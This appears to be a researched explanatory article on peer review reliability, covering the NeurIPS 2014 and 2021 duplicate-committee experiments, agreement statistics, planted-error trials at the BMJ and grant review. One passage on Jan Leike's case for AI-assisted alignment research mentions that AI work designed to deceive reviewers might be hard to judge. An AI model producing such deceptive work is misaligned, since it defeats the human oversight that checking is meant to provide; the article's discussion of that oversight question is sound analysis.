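# Peer review, replication and the difficulty of judging research claims

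## How research claims are judged, and how the judges are measured

Peer review is the assessment of a manuscript by other researchers in the field before a journal or conference decides whether to accept it. Most scientific journals and the large machine-learning conferences rely on it. Reviewers spend a few hours on work that may have taken months or years, and they rarely repeat any of it. This makes sense only if judging expert research is much easier than doing it, and it is not obvious how to test that. Experiments on peer review are scarce. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, counted 52 published up to 2025, across journals, conferences and funding agencies.

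The question matters more now that AI systems can write research papers. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) reports that NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, received 30,709 submissions in 2026, up from 9,122 in 2021, and that the journal *Science* ties the surge to AI. Some researchers also expect AI systems to do much of the work on making AI safe while people check the results, because they think evaluating work is easier than generating it.

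### From submission to decision

A journal's editor decides which manuscripts to publish. Under *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, recommendations from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), the editor may reject a manuscript without sending it out for review, and may accept or reject one against the reviewers' advice. If a manuscript looks promising, the editor invites experts, usually from outside the journal's staff, to review it. Silverchair's *Everyone in scholarly publishing has heard the warning*, based on the publishing-technology firm's own data, reports that editors now send an average of 4.5 invitations for every review they secure, nearly double the number in 2018. The reviewers write reports and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection, and a revised manuscript may go back to them for another round.

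In *A billion-dollar donation*, Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021) estimated that out of 100 submissions, editors reject 45 without review (a "desk rejection"), reject 25 after review and accept 30. They called the figures speculative. Many of the rejected manuscripts go to another journal, where new reviewers usually start over because they don't receive the first journal's reports.

A conference handles all its submissions at once, against fixed dates. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook describes a procedure in which reviewers first mark the papers they would like to read, and the organisers use these bids to match papers with reviewers. Authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities. Each reviewer writes a report, scores the paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and adds an overall score from 1 to 6. The authors then respond in writing but may not revise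 the paper at this stage. The reviewers discuss the paper with an area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of submissions and recommends a decision on each. A senior area chair compares decisions across about ten area chairs, and the program chairs, who run the conference, settle the complicated cases. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, each paper gets about three reviews and roughly one in four is accepted.

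The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large machine-learning venue, works in much the same way, except that anyone can read the exchanges between authors and reviewers as they happen. Its process takes three to four months from deadline to decision, according to *Hands-Off or Hands-On?* (2026).

### What reviewers see, and how long they look

Reviewers mostly work from the manuscript alone. They judge whether the work is plausible, rigorous and coherent based on its choice of methods, its argument and its fit with what the field already knows. As Boudreau points out, they do not check the results by repeating the study or reanalysing its data.

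Journals and conferences differ in how they check data and code. Some medical editors ask an independent biostatistician to analyse a trial's data before they accept the paper, ICMJE notes, while others only ask the authors to state whether anyone else may see the data. NeurIPS encourages authors to submit code, but reviewers need not open the supplementary material. ICLR reviewers read papers that report benchmark results (the scores of AI systems on standard tests) without re-running the benchmarks, according to *Execution and Evaluation* (2026). On the NeurIPS review form, reviewers rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and the description of level 3, "fairly confident", includes the words "Math/other details were not carefully checked".

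Estimates of how long a review takes differ a good deal. The lowest, about two hours, comes from a randomised trial of reviewer training at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, described in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004). Reviewers recorded their own time on three test papers. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) reports that trained reviewers took 117 minutes on average for the third paper and untrained reviewers 109. This estimate may be low, because the same reviewers had spent longer on the first two papers and all of them knew they were taking part in an unpaid study.

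Surveys give higher estimates of reviewing time. Among those that Aczel and colleagues collected, one found a median of 5 hours and two others found means of 6 and 8.5 hours. Respondents to the survey in *Scientific sinkhole* reported about 4 hours for a first review and 2 for a review of the revised paper. *Inside The Unjournal* (Reinstein, 2025) reports a mean of 9.6 hours and a range from 3 to 32 among evaluators at The Unjournal, which commissions evaluations of research outside the journal system. Even the highest of these averages is little more than one working day, and the survey figures are probably too high because people tend to overestimate how long they work.

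### Four things a judge may be asked

Suppose a trial reports that a new drug shortens hospital stays by a day. A judge might assess whether the result is important, which depends on what a day is worth to patients and hospitals and on what other drugs already do. Or the judge might assess whether the reasoning is sound, by checking that the researchers assigned patients to the drug at random, chose a suitable analysis and drew no more from it than it supports. Whether the claim is true is a separate question, because it concerns patients who were never in the trial. Someone may also need to check whether the data are real, meaning that the patients existed and stayed in hospital for as long as the tables show.

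Journals and conferences built peer review to judge whether research is important and sound. The NeurIPS criteria closely match these two aims. "Quality" covers technical soundness and support for the claims, "significance" and "originality" cover importance, and "clarity" concerns the writing. Medical journals are less uniform in what they want from reviewers. Bruce and colleagues describe the functions of peer review as poorly defined, and say that some editors want reviewers to assess novelty, others scientific rigour and others clinical relevance.

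Reviewers can address truth only indirectly, because a sound study can still give a false result by chance. The usual guard against this is the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Many fields call a result "statistically significant" if its p-value is below 0.05. Statistical power is the probability that a study will give a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. Schroter and colleagues planned their trial for a power of 0.9, so that it would have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.4 points on their five-point scale of review quality.

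With a threshold of 0.05, about one in twenty well-run tests of a useless drug will look like a success, and the manuscript may contain no sign of the error. To find out, researchers have to repeat the study on new patients. More generally, Boudreau notes that correctness often emerges only after publication, through replication, criticism and use. Mathematics is the exception, since a sound proof establishes that its theorem is true. Even there, NeurIPS (2026) does not expect reviewers of theory papers to verify every line.

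Reviewers have the least evidence to work with when judging whether data are real. None of the four NeurIPS scores covers this, and a competent forger can produce a table that looks genuine. The raw records could settle the question. ICMJE holds that investigators have a duty to keep them for at least ten years, but this helps an inquiry after publication much more than it helps a reviewer before it. A reviewer who passes a fraudulent paper may therefore have done everything the journal asked. Readers who take "peer-reviewed" to mean "checked" will wrongly assume that someone verified the data.

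### Measuring agreement

The cheapest way to study judges is to give the same papers to two of them and see how often they reach the same verdict. This share is the raw agreement. It can mislead badly when one verdict is much more common than the other, and at selective journals and conferences rejection is. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

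Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each accepted as many papers as before but picked them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Suppose two reviewers each read the same 100 papers, and each recommends accepting five, but not the same five.

| | Second reviewer accepts | Second reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer accepts** | 0 | 5 |
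| **First reviewer rejects** | 5 | 90 |

If two reviewers each accept 5 of 100 papers and have no accepted paper in common, they still agree on 90 papers, all of them rejections. Two people who each accept 5% of papers at random will both accept a given paper with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 and both reject it with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so chance agreement is 0.905. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, which is slightly worse than chance. If each reviewer had accepted 50 papers and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.8.

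Conferences can measure agreement more directly, as the share of one committee's accepted papers that a second committee also accepts. If both committees chose at random, that share would roughly equal the acceptance rate. For example, two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers would have about a quarter of their lists in common.

### Agreement and correctness

All of these figures measure reliability, the extent to which judges of the same work agree. Validity is the extent to which their judgments are right. In *The present and future of peer review*, Aczel, Barwich and colleagues (2025) treat the two as separate problems: reviewers often disagree, and they also miss major errors. They add that researchers studying validity have no agreed standard for what makes a review good.

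Judges can agree closely and still be wrong. Reviewers with the same training can overlook the same problems, and two people who read the same fabricated table will probably both believe it. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their simulation of conference reviewing, which counts any taste that all readers share as quality, whether or not it is right.

Low agreement between reviewers is harder to interpret. Boudreau argues that even well-qualified reviewers will sometimes disagree, because expertise is narrow and specialists notice different things. A statistician may reject a drug trial for its analysis while a clinician who missed the problem recommends it. The editor learns something from this pair that two statisticians might not have provided. But when a question has one right answer, such as whether a proof contains a fatal gap, disagreement limits how accurate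 the reviewers can be. If two reviewers give opposite answers on 30% of papers, one of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 15%. High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because two reviewers who never disagree might be right about everything or wrong about everything.

To measure validity, someone has to know the answer independently of the reviewers. Repeating a study on new data can show whether its claim is true, and an investigation or a confession can show whether its data are real. To test how well reviewers judge soundness, researchers can plant errors in a manuscript so that they know what reviewers should find. Schroter and colleagues did this with previously published papers. Two researchers, who did not know which reviewers had received training, then counted the major planted errors that each report mentioned.

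A reviewer's detection rate is the share of known errors that the reviewer reports. A reviewer could reach 100% by objecting to every sentence, so false positives, meaning reported errors that are not errors, need to be counted too. Suppose a manuscript contains ten planted errors. One reviewer reports four problems, all of them planted. Another reports 60, of which eight are planted. The second reviewer's detection rate is 80%, against 40% for the first, but the editor also has 52 other complaints to look into. Some of these may be real errors that nobody planted, so someone with the right expertise has to check them to tell which are false positives.

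A low detection rate can also understate how many errors a reviewer is able to find. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to condemn the paper. That would be enough for the editor's decision, but it doesn't show how many of the remaining errors those reviewers would have caught if they had kept looking.

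## Two committees for the same papers: the NeurIPS experiments of 2014 and 2021

A conference can measure how much its decisions depend on the reviewers by having a second committee put the same papers through the whole review process. NeurIPS did this in 2014 and again in 2021. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, calls these the only direct measurements of how often new reviewers would change a conference's decision. The 2021 experiment added about 10% to the work of reviewers and chairs.

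### Designs and results

In 2014 the program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random. They divided the reviewers at random into two groups, and divided the area chairs by hand so that both groups had the expertise they needed. Each chosen paper went to both groups, and its authors answered two sets of reviews. The conference accepted a paper if either committee wanted it. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the verdicts on the 166 papers that completed the process:

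| 2014 | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee 2 accepts** | 22 | 22 |
| **Committee 2 rejects** | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%, close to the chairs' forecasts of 25% (Cortes) and 20% (Lawrence). Researchers were more surprised by how few accepted papers the committees had in common. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 were on both lists, so a rerun would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. Because the sample was small, Cortes and Lawrence put the share that would be accepted again anywhere from 38% to a little over 60%.

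By 2021 NeurIPS received more than five times as many submissions as in 2014, and researchers often complained that reviewing had become noisier. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe how that year's program chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. The chairs again chose 10% of submissions at random, gave each paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, and split these people at random between two copies of the paper. The committees did not know that a second copy existed. Authors learned of it just before the first reviews came out, and the chairs asked them to answer each set of reviews independently. A paper was accepted if either committee accepted it, unless someone had found a fatal flaw.

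The analysis covers the 882 duplicated papers that were still under review when the first reviews came out:

| 2021 | Second copy accepted | Second copy rejected | Second copy withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First copy accepted** | 99 | 107 | 0 |
| **First copy rejected** | 96 | 462 | 0 |
| **First copy withdrawn** | 0 | 0 | 118 |

The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rates, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is therefore (0.770 − 0.649) / (1 − 0.649), or about 0.34. The same calculation for 2014 gives 0.33, so there is no sign that the conference's growth made decisions less consistent.

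The 2021 figure includes the 118 withdrawn papers as agreements. This is defensible, because authors were most likely to withdraw a paper that both committees seemed about to reject, but neither committee decided on these papers. Without them, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, or 26.6%, as Huang also calculates. The disagreement rate expected by chance would be 38.7%, and kappa falls to about 0.31.

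In 2021, as in 2014, about half of the accepted papers would have been different if another committee had reviewed the submissions. On average, each committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted, while a committee choosing at random would have rejected about 77%. A paper rejected by one committee had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other.

Authors may have slightly distorted these results. Some put more effort into answering the reviews of whichever copy had the better scores, and for 50 papers they commented only on that copy. This could have pushed the two verdicts apart, but the conference accepted only two of those 50 papers, so they can't explain many of the 203 splits.

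### How much reviewers' scores have in common

The two committees' average scores for the same paper had a correlation of 0.55 in 2014. A correlation of 1 would mean that one committee's scores predicted the other's exactly, and 0 that they were no help. In 2021 the correlation was about 0.58 when the first reviews came out and 0.59 at the end, so discussion among reviewers and answers from authors brought the two committees hardly any closer together.

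To see where the differences come from, Cortes and Lawrence treated every score as a sum of three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's general harshness or leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

When the chairs fitted this model to about 6,000 scores from 2014, the variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Differences in reviewers' harshness therefore explain little of the disagreement. After the chairs corrected for harshness, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

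The shared part of each score may be less than half. Averaging three reviewers' scores cancels out some of their individual opinions, so if half of each score were shared, the two committees' averages should have had a correlation of about 0.75. The actual correlation of 0.55 implies that only about 29% of the variation was shared. For 2021, Huang gets 26% or 32%, depending on whether each committee had four reviewers or three. A likely reason for the gap is that reviewers on the same committee read each other's reviews and move their scores closer together, which raises the model's estimate of how much of each score reflects quality that everyone can see.

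### Why stricter selection made outcomes more arbitrary

NeurIPS presents most accepted papers as posters and picks a few for talks, called "spotlights" and "orals". In 2021 it accepted 2,334 papers, of which 260 were spotlights and 55 were orals. Area chairs also marked recommendations that could reasonably move up or down a level. Beygelzimer and colleagues used these marks to work out what would have happened if the conference had drawn its line elsewhere:

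| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Committees split on | Improvement on chance | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 5.4% | 8% | 88.8% |
| All except posters that could move down | 16.0% | 20.3% | 25% | 63.2% |
| Actual recommendations | 22.7% | 23.0% | 35% | 50.6% |
| Actual, plus rejections that could move up | 34.4% | 29.4% | 35% | 42.7% |

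The improvement on chance is in effect kappa written as a percentage. Disagreement falls as the conference becomes stricter, but the disagreement expected by chance falls almost as fast, so the drop is little evidence of better judgment. At the level of orals and spotlights, the committees did barely better than chance. Accepting a third of the papers would not have improved on chance any more than accepting a quarter did.

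A strict cutoff probably falls among papers that most reviewers like, where differences in quality are small compared with differences in opinion. The very low figure in the first row could also arise because chairs choose talks partly for their interest to a broad audience, which may be more a matter of taste than whether a paper is good enough to publish.

A committee's favourite papers, those it recommended for a talk, were almost as likely to be rejected by the other committee as those it recommended for a poster. Of the 54 recommendations for a talk, 26 (48%) were for papers the other committee rejected, compared with 177 of the 347 recommendations for a poster (51%).

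### Leike's argument from the 2021 results

Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, cited the 2021 results in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* as evidence that evaluating research is easier than producing it. This was one of several reasons he gave for expecting people to be able to use AI systems for alignment research. He put the work of writing a NeurIPS paper at more than 1,000 hours, or a few months full-time, while four reviews at three hours each take 12 hours. The committees agreed on 77% of accept or reject decisions and, by his account, on accepting papers rated as orals or spotlights 94% of the time. He called this "an incredibly high agreement rate" for so much less effort.

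Leike acknowledged that academic research is notoriously difficult to evaluate, and claimed only that the experiment supports his principle "at least for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS". The result did not prove that the principle holds for alignment research, and he warned that work designed to deceive might be much harder to judge. As a test of his argument, he suggested that if reviewers agreed no more often than by chance, that should count as evidence against alignment research being easy to automate.

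The committees' 77% agreement passes this test. Chance alone would give about 65%, so their agreement was roughly a third of the way from chance to perfect, a kappa of 0.34. Leike also noted that people who rate the answers of OpenAI's models agree with each other only 70 to 80% of the time. Raw percentages are a poor way to compare the two groups, because the agreement expected by chance can differ. If those raters were choosing the better of two answers, chance would give 50%, and 75% agreement would mean a kappa of 0.5, higher than the committees'.

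The 94% agreement on talks is only slightly better than chance. One committee picked 29 papers for talks and the other picked 25, with three in common, so they disagreed on 48 of the 882 papers and agreed on 94.6%. Two committees picking 29 and 25 papers at random would have agreed on 94.1%, so kappa is only about 0.08. Almost all of the agreement is on the 831 papers that neither committee picked. Of the 51 papers that at least one committee picked, they agreed on three. That is more than the 0.8 expected by chance, but random picks would produce an overlap of three or more about one time in 20.

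The 2023 paper gives the disagreement at this threshold as 5.8% in its text but as 48 of 882, or 5.4%, in its table. An earlier blog post by the same program chairs, *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, reported a 3% improvement on chance instead of 8%, so the 5.8% is probably left over from that first calculation. If 5.8% were correct, Leike's case at this threshold would be even weaker.

The claim about the ordinary accept line holds up. With about a hundredth of the authors' effort, a committee produced a list that shared about half its papers with another committee's list, compared with the 23% expected by chance. One committee's decisions therefore provide real information about what another committee will accept, but not about whether the papers are correct.

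### Scores and later citations

To assess the 2014 decisions, Cortes and Lawrence counted the papers' citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, they found no correlation between reviewers' scores and citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, 427 of which had appeared at other conferences or in journals. For the traced papers, the correlation was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the process was good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones.

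"Good" overstates a correlation of 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in citations. Part of the contrast may also be a statistical effect, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and scores that vary little can't predict much. Rejection may have reduced some papers' readership, whatever their quality. Citations measure influence, so even a perfect correlation would not show that reviewers can tell which results are true.

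Among accepted papers, two other ratings correlated more strongly with citations. The correlation was 0.16 for reviewers' answers to a separate question about potential impact and 0.25 for their confidence in their own reviews. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers may also cite more.

Grant reviewers have a similar record with the best proposals. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, analysed 102,740 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all in the top 20% by review score. The scores were poor predictors of how productive a project would be. The narrow range of scores also limits this result, but a funder with little money has to choose within that range.

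### What authors think of their own papers

Lack of time or knowledge can't fully explain disagreement, because authors disagree about their own papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues summarise a survey of authors that the NeurIPS chairs ran in 2021. The median author expected a 70% chance of acceptance, but only about 26% of papers got in. When an author had one paper accepted and another rejected, the author ranked the rejected one higher about a third of the time. Co-authors who ranked their joint papers also disagreed with each other about a third of the time, compared with half the time for random rankings.

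Co-authors have spent months on the work, so some of this disagreement would presumably remain even if reviewers had more time. But the survey asked authors to rank papers by scientific contribution, and people who disagree about that may well agree on whether a proof is correct.

Authors' rankings of their own submissions contain useful information. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a study of the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that used these rankings to adjust reviewers' scores. The adjusted scores were better than the original ones at estimating the score a paper could expect from reviewers in general. Su and Su report in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that ICML began using such rankings in 2026 to identify low-quality reviews.

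### Conferences since 2021

Huang tried to estimate from ICLR's public reviews how much a rerun of the conference would change its decisions. He fitted a statistical model to 134,912 reviews from 2017 to 2025 and used it to simulate two committees for each of the 28,476 papers that had scores and a final decision. This excluded withdrawn papers. The simulated committees disagreed on 20 to 25% of papers, with no robust trend over the period, although submissions grew about 24-fold.

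The true figure may be higher. When Huang checked his method against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, assuming four reviewers per paper, it predicted 21.9% disagreement, but the actual rate was 26.6%. His model treats reviewers who converge in discussion as if they had all seen the same quality, and it leaves out chance variation among area chairs, either of which could explain the gap.

A conference's size may also make scores harder to compare across fields. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) reports that ICLR papers with the same average score have different chances of acceptance depending on their field. The largest gap was eightfold, though most were much smaller. The gaps aren't necessarily unfair to any field, since papers with the same score may differ in quality.

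*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes an experiment at ICML 2026 that randomly assigned some reviewers to a ban on language models and others to a policy that allowed limited help from them. The assigned policy made almost no difference to scores or decisions, but 22.5% of survey respondents under the ban admitted using a language model anyway, which weakens the comparison. The experiment also did not measure whether two committees would agree more often if their reviewers had such help.

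### Journals and funding agencies

Agreement at journals looks lower than at NeurIPS. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found a mean kappa of 0.17, half that of the NeurIPS committees. Studies with more manuscripts tended to report lower agreement, and Bornmann and colleagues advise readers to be wary of studies that report high agreement.

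The comparison is unfair to journals, though, because their figure measures agreement between individual reviewers, while a NeurIPS committee combines several reviewers' judgments. Individual reviewers at conferences don't agree much more than those at journals. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences and found that two reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50%, so this corresponds to a kappa of 0.22.

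Some researchers think kappa understates how much reviewers agree when one verdict is much more common than the others. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* makes this case with data from a German medical journal. A different statistic showed substantial agreement about which papers to accept, though not about which to reject. This is a reasonable objection to comparing kappas across journals with very different acceptance rates. It doesn't apply to the NeurIPS orals and spotlights, where the committees had three papers in common, a count that doesn't depend on kappa.

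The best-known test of journals is older and less careful. In 1982 the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci reported that they had resubmitted published articles, under invented names and institutions, to the journals that had printed them. According to *Publishing Without Journals* (2026), only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed. Nine articles went on to review, and the journals rejected eight, mostly for "serious methodological flaws".

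If each accepted article had a 50% chance of being rejected on a second review, as at NeurIPS, at least eight of the nine would be rejected only about 2% of the time. So either these journals were less consistent than NeurIPS or something else had changed. If reviewers' judgments are noisy, a journal that rejects most submissions will also reject most of the articles it once accepted. The articles also no longer carried their authors' real names and institutions. In an experiment at the WSDM 2017 conference, also described in *Publishing Without Journals*, reviewers who could see who had written a paper favoured famous authors and prestigious institutions more than reviewers who could not. Nine articles are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

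Research funders have tested their reviewers more thoroughly. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 NIH grant applications under conditions that closely imitated the agency's own, and found no agreement about the applications' quality. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, quotes the investigators as saying that each reviewer was consistent, but that different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses. Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* explains that NIH had funded all of the applications, some at once and others after revision. This made the test hard, because the reviewers never saw a truly bad application.

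Agreement is better, but still low, when reviewers see a normal mix of applications. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Between 18% and 29% of the variation in individual scores reflected differences between applications, similar to the estimates for NeurIPS. A funder would have to average the scores of at least eight reviewers to raise this share to 75%, a common standard for good reliability. Subject experts disagreed somewhat more than general panel members, perhaps because they notice more points to dispute.

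Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, reached a more favourable result for 24,897 applications to a European Union programme. Reviewers' scores typically differed from an application's average score by only about five points out of 100. But if nearly all applications get similar scores, reviewers can agree closely and still fail to tell applications apart. One of the Norwegian funders had both the smallest differences between reviewers and the lowest reliability.

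Grant reviewers also seem to agree more about bad work than good work. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81 to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35% of the top-scoring ones. When few applications score well, chance produces some of this gap, as it did with the NeurIPS talks.

### Whether the disagreement is legitimate

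Reviewers may disagree because they want different things from a paper. In 2014, NeurIPS reviewers had to sum up the conference's four criteria in a single score. A reviewer who cares most about originality and one who cares most about rigour can read the same paper correctly and score it differently. Cortes and Lawrence suggest scoring different aspects of a paper separately and letting the program committee decide how to weigh them.

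They also doubt that conferences should aim for as much consistency as possible. If reviewers will make mistakes anyway, it may be better for them to make different ones, so that a good but unusual paper has a chance somewhere. In a later talk, *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*, Lawrence concludes that "inconsistent errors are better than consistent errors". This makes sense when authors can submit to another conference, but less sense for a one-time decision.

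Hesselberg and colleagues accept that some disagreement is useful but think there is a limit. They argue that if another set of reviewers would probably have reversed a funding decision, the process is unreliable, even if every reviewer had good reasons. They compare such a process to a thermometer whose readings, taken moments apart, differ by 3 °C.

The NeurIPS chairs have some evidence on how much of the disagreement was of this kind. In 2021 they showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two had split, and received comments on 99 of the 203. In 48% of the responses, the chair said that the paper was borderline and that there had been no real disagreement. In 45% the chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee was right. The chairs who replied may have been the more diligent ones, and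 only 18 papers received comments from both committees. Disagreement also falls from 23.0% to 16.0% if one counts verdicts as consistent when the area chair had marked the paper as able to move across the acceptance line.

Some of the remaining splits arose because one committee had found an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or closely related earlier work that the other had missed, rather than from differences of taste. The conference eventually rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, including one chosen as a spotlight, because it considered them fatally flawed. For two more papers, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. The experiment could reveal such problems only when one committee caught them, so it doesn't show how many both committees missed.

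## Errors planted in manuscripts: the BMJ trials and their successors

Planted errors can reveal flaws that every reviewer misses, which the NeurIPS experiments could not do. An early *BMJ* trial, *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (Godlee, Gale and Martyn, 1998), tested whether reviewers find more problems when they don't know who wrote a paper, or when they have to sign their reports. The researchers put eight weaknesses into a paper that the journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. Neither blinding nor signing made a difference, and the 221 reviewers who replied mentioned two of the eight weaknesses on average.

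In the same year, William Baxt and colleagues described a similar test in which reviewers for an American emergency-medicine journal received a report of a made-up drug trial. The reviewers missed about two thirds of the report's ten major errors, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

### The *BMJ* training trial

Schroter and colleagues' trial of reviewer training was larger and gave each reviewer three papers instead of one. About half of the 1,256 reviewers they considered agreed to take part. The test papers were published reports of randomised trials, all comparing ways of organising clinical work, so that reviewers from any specialty could follow them. The researchers removed the authors' names, changed the titles and put nine major and five minor errors into each paper.

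All the reviewers assessed the first paper without training. One group then attended a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a randomised trial critically. Another received a self-teaching package with the same material, and a control group received nothing. The second paper followed two to three months later and the third about six months after that.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, report the errors found by the 607 reviewers in the trial. On the first paper they found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, a detection rate of 29%, and the three groups did about equally well. The results for the later papers were:

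| Mean number of major errors found, out of nine | Second paper | Third paper |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| Self-teaching package | 3.14 | 3.37 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| All reviewers | 2.71 | 3.0 |

Reviewers were worse at finding minor errors. *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022) reports that they found between 0.85 and 1.09 of the five on average.

These averages probably overstate how many errors a typical reviewer finds. People who dropped out after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued, so the later papers went to a somewhat better group. But reviewers may have made less effort than usual because they knew it was a study. A few discovered through literature searches that the papers came from published articles. Some of them assumed the work must be good, while others realised someone had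 tampered with it and looked harder.

A paper with 14 planted errors is also unlike most real submissions. More recent tests are designed to avoid this. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, for example, puts only four errors into each copy of a paper.

### Which errors reviewers caught

Reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other error in all three papers. Randomisation is supposed to make the treated and untreated groups alike at the start of a trial, so a biased procedure can produce a difference that the treatment did not cause. Although any course on clinical trials covers this, only a little over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned the error, and fewer than 40% of the others did.

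Errors about the study's context were among those reviewers were most likely to miss. Schroter and colleagues concluded that editors should not assume reviewers will detect most major errors.

### What training achieved

Trained reviewers found roughly one more major error than the control group in the second paper. In the third paper the advantage was a little smaller and no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for performance on the first paper and for the number of comparisons. Two editors also rated the quality of every review on a five-point scale. The self-taught group scored 2.85 on the second paper and the control group 2.56, a smaller gap than the 0.4 points the researchers had decided in advance would matter to an editor.

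Training had a larger and more lasting effect on verdicts. For the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, compared with 84% of the workshop group and 76% of the control group. For the third, 91% of the self-taught group and 74% of the control group did so. Rejection was the right verdict on papers this bad, but reviewers never saw a version without the planted errors, so the trial can't show whether they had learned to recognise bad papers or had simply become harsher.

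Bruce and colleagues pooled four randomised trials of reviewer training, including this one, and found no effect on the quality of reviews. Between them, the trials tested workshops, self-teaching, mentoring by senior reviewers and feedback from editors. Their results varied widely, however, and many participants dropped out.

A day's training may be too short. Schroter and colleagues cite earlier observational research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews, and *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* recommends longer programmes that would test reviewers on sample manuscripts. But the evidence is mixed. In *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, Callaham and Tercier (2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 experienced reviewers with editors' ratings of 2,856 of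 their reviews. Neither academic rank nor formal training in statistics or critical appraisal predicted who wrote better reviews.

### Whether reviewers stop after a fatal flaw

In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at the University of Oxford, described unknowingly reviewing a *BMJ* test paper with eight errors, apparently the one from 1998. She stopped once she had found enough to condemn it. She told the editors that the paper had fatal flaws, listed three of them, and said it would probably never be publishable. She offered to look more closely if they wanted a fuller report, but they never asked for one. Greenhalgh is sure that many other reviewers would have done the same, and she argues that the *BMJ* treated reviewing as a technical task of spotting errors when it is a task of interpretation and judgment.

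If this were the main reason for the low counts, reviewers who did not recommend rejection should have listed at least as many errors as those who did, because they had no reason to stop early. In the 2008 analysis, they listed fewer. Baxt and colleagues likewise found that reviewers who recommended rejection had found 39% of the major errors, compared with 30% for those who asked for a revision and 17% for those who wanted to accept the paper. The reviewers who asked for a revision had the most reason to be thorough, since authors revise a paper by working through the reviewers' comments.

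This doesn't refute Greenhalgh. Finding errors leads people to reject a paper, so the reviewers who rejected it would have listed more errors than the others even if many of them had stopped early. Their real detection rate could be well above 29%. But her explanation doesn't cover reviewers who were willing to let the paper through. In the *BMJ* trial, 30% of the reviewers who continued and 42% of those who dropped out had not recommended rejecting the first paper.

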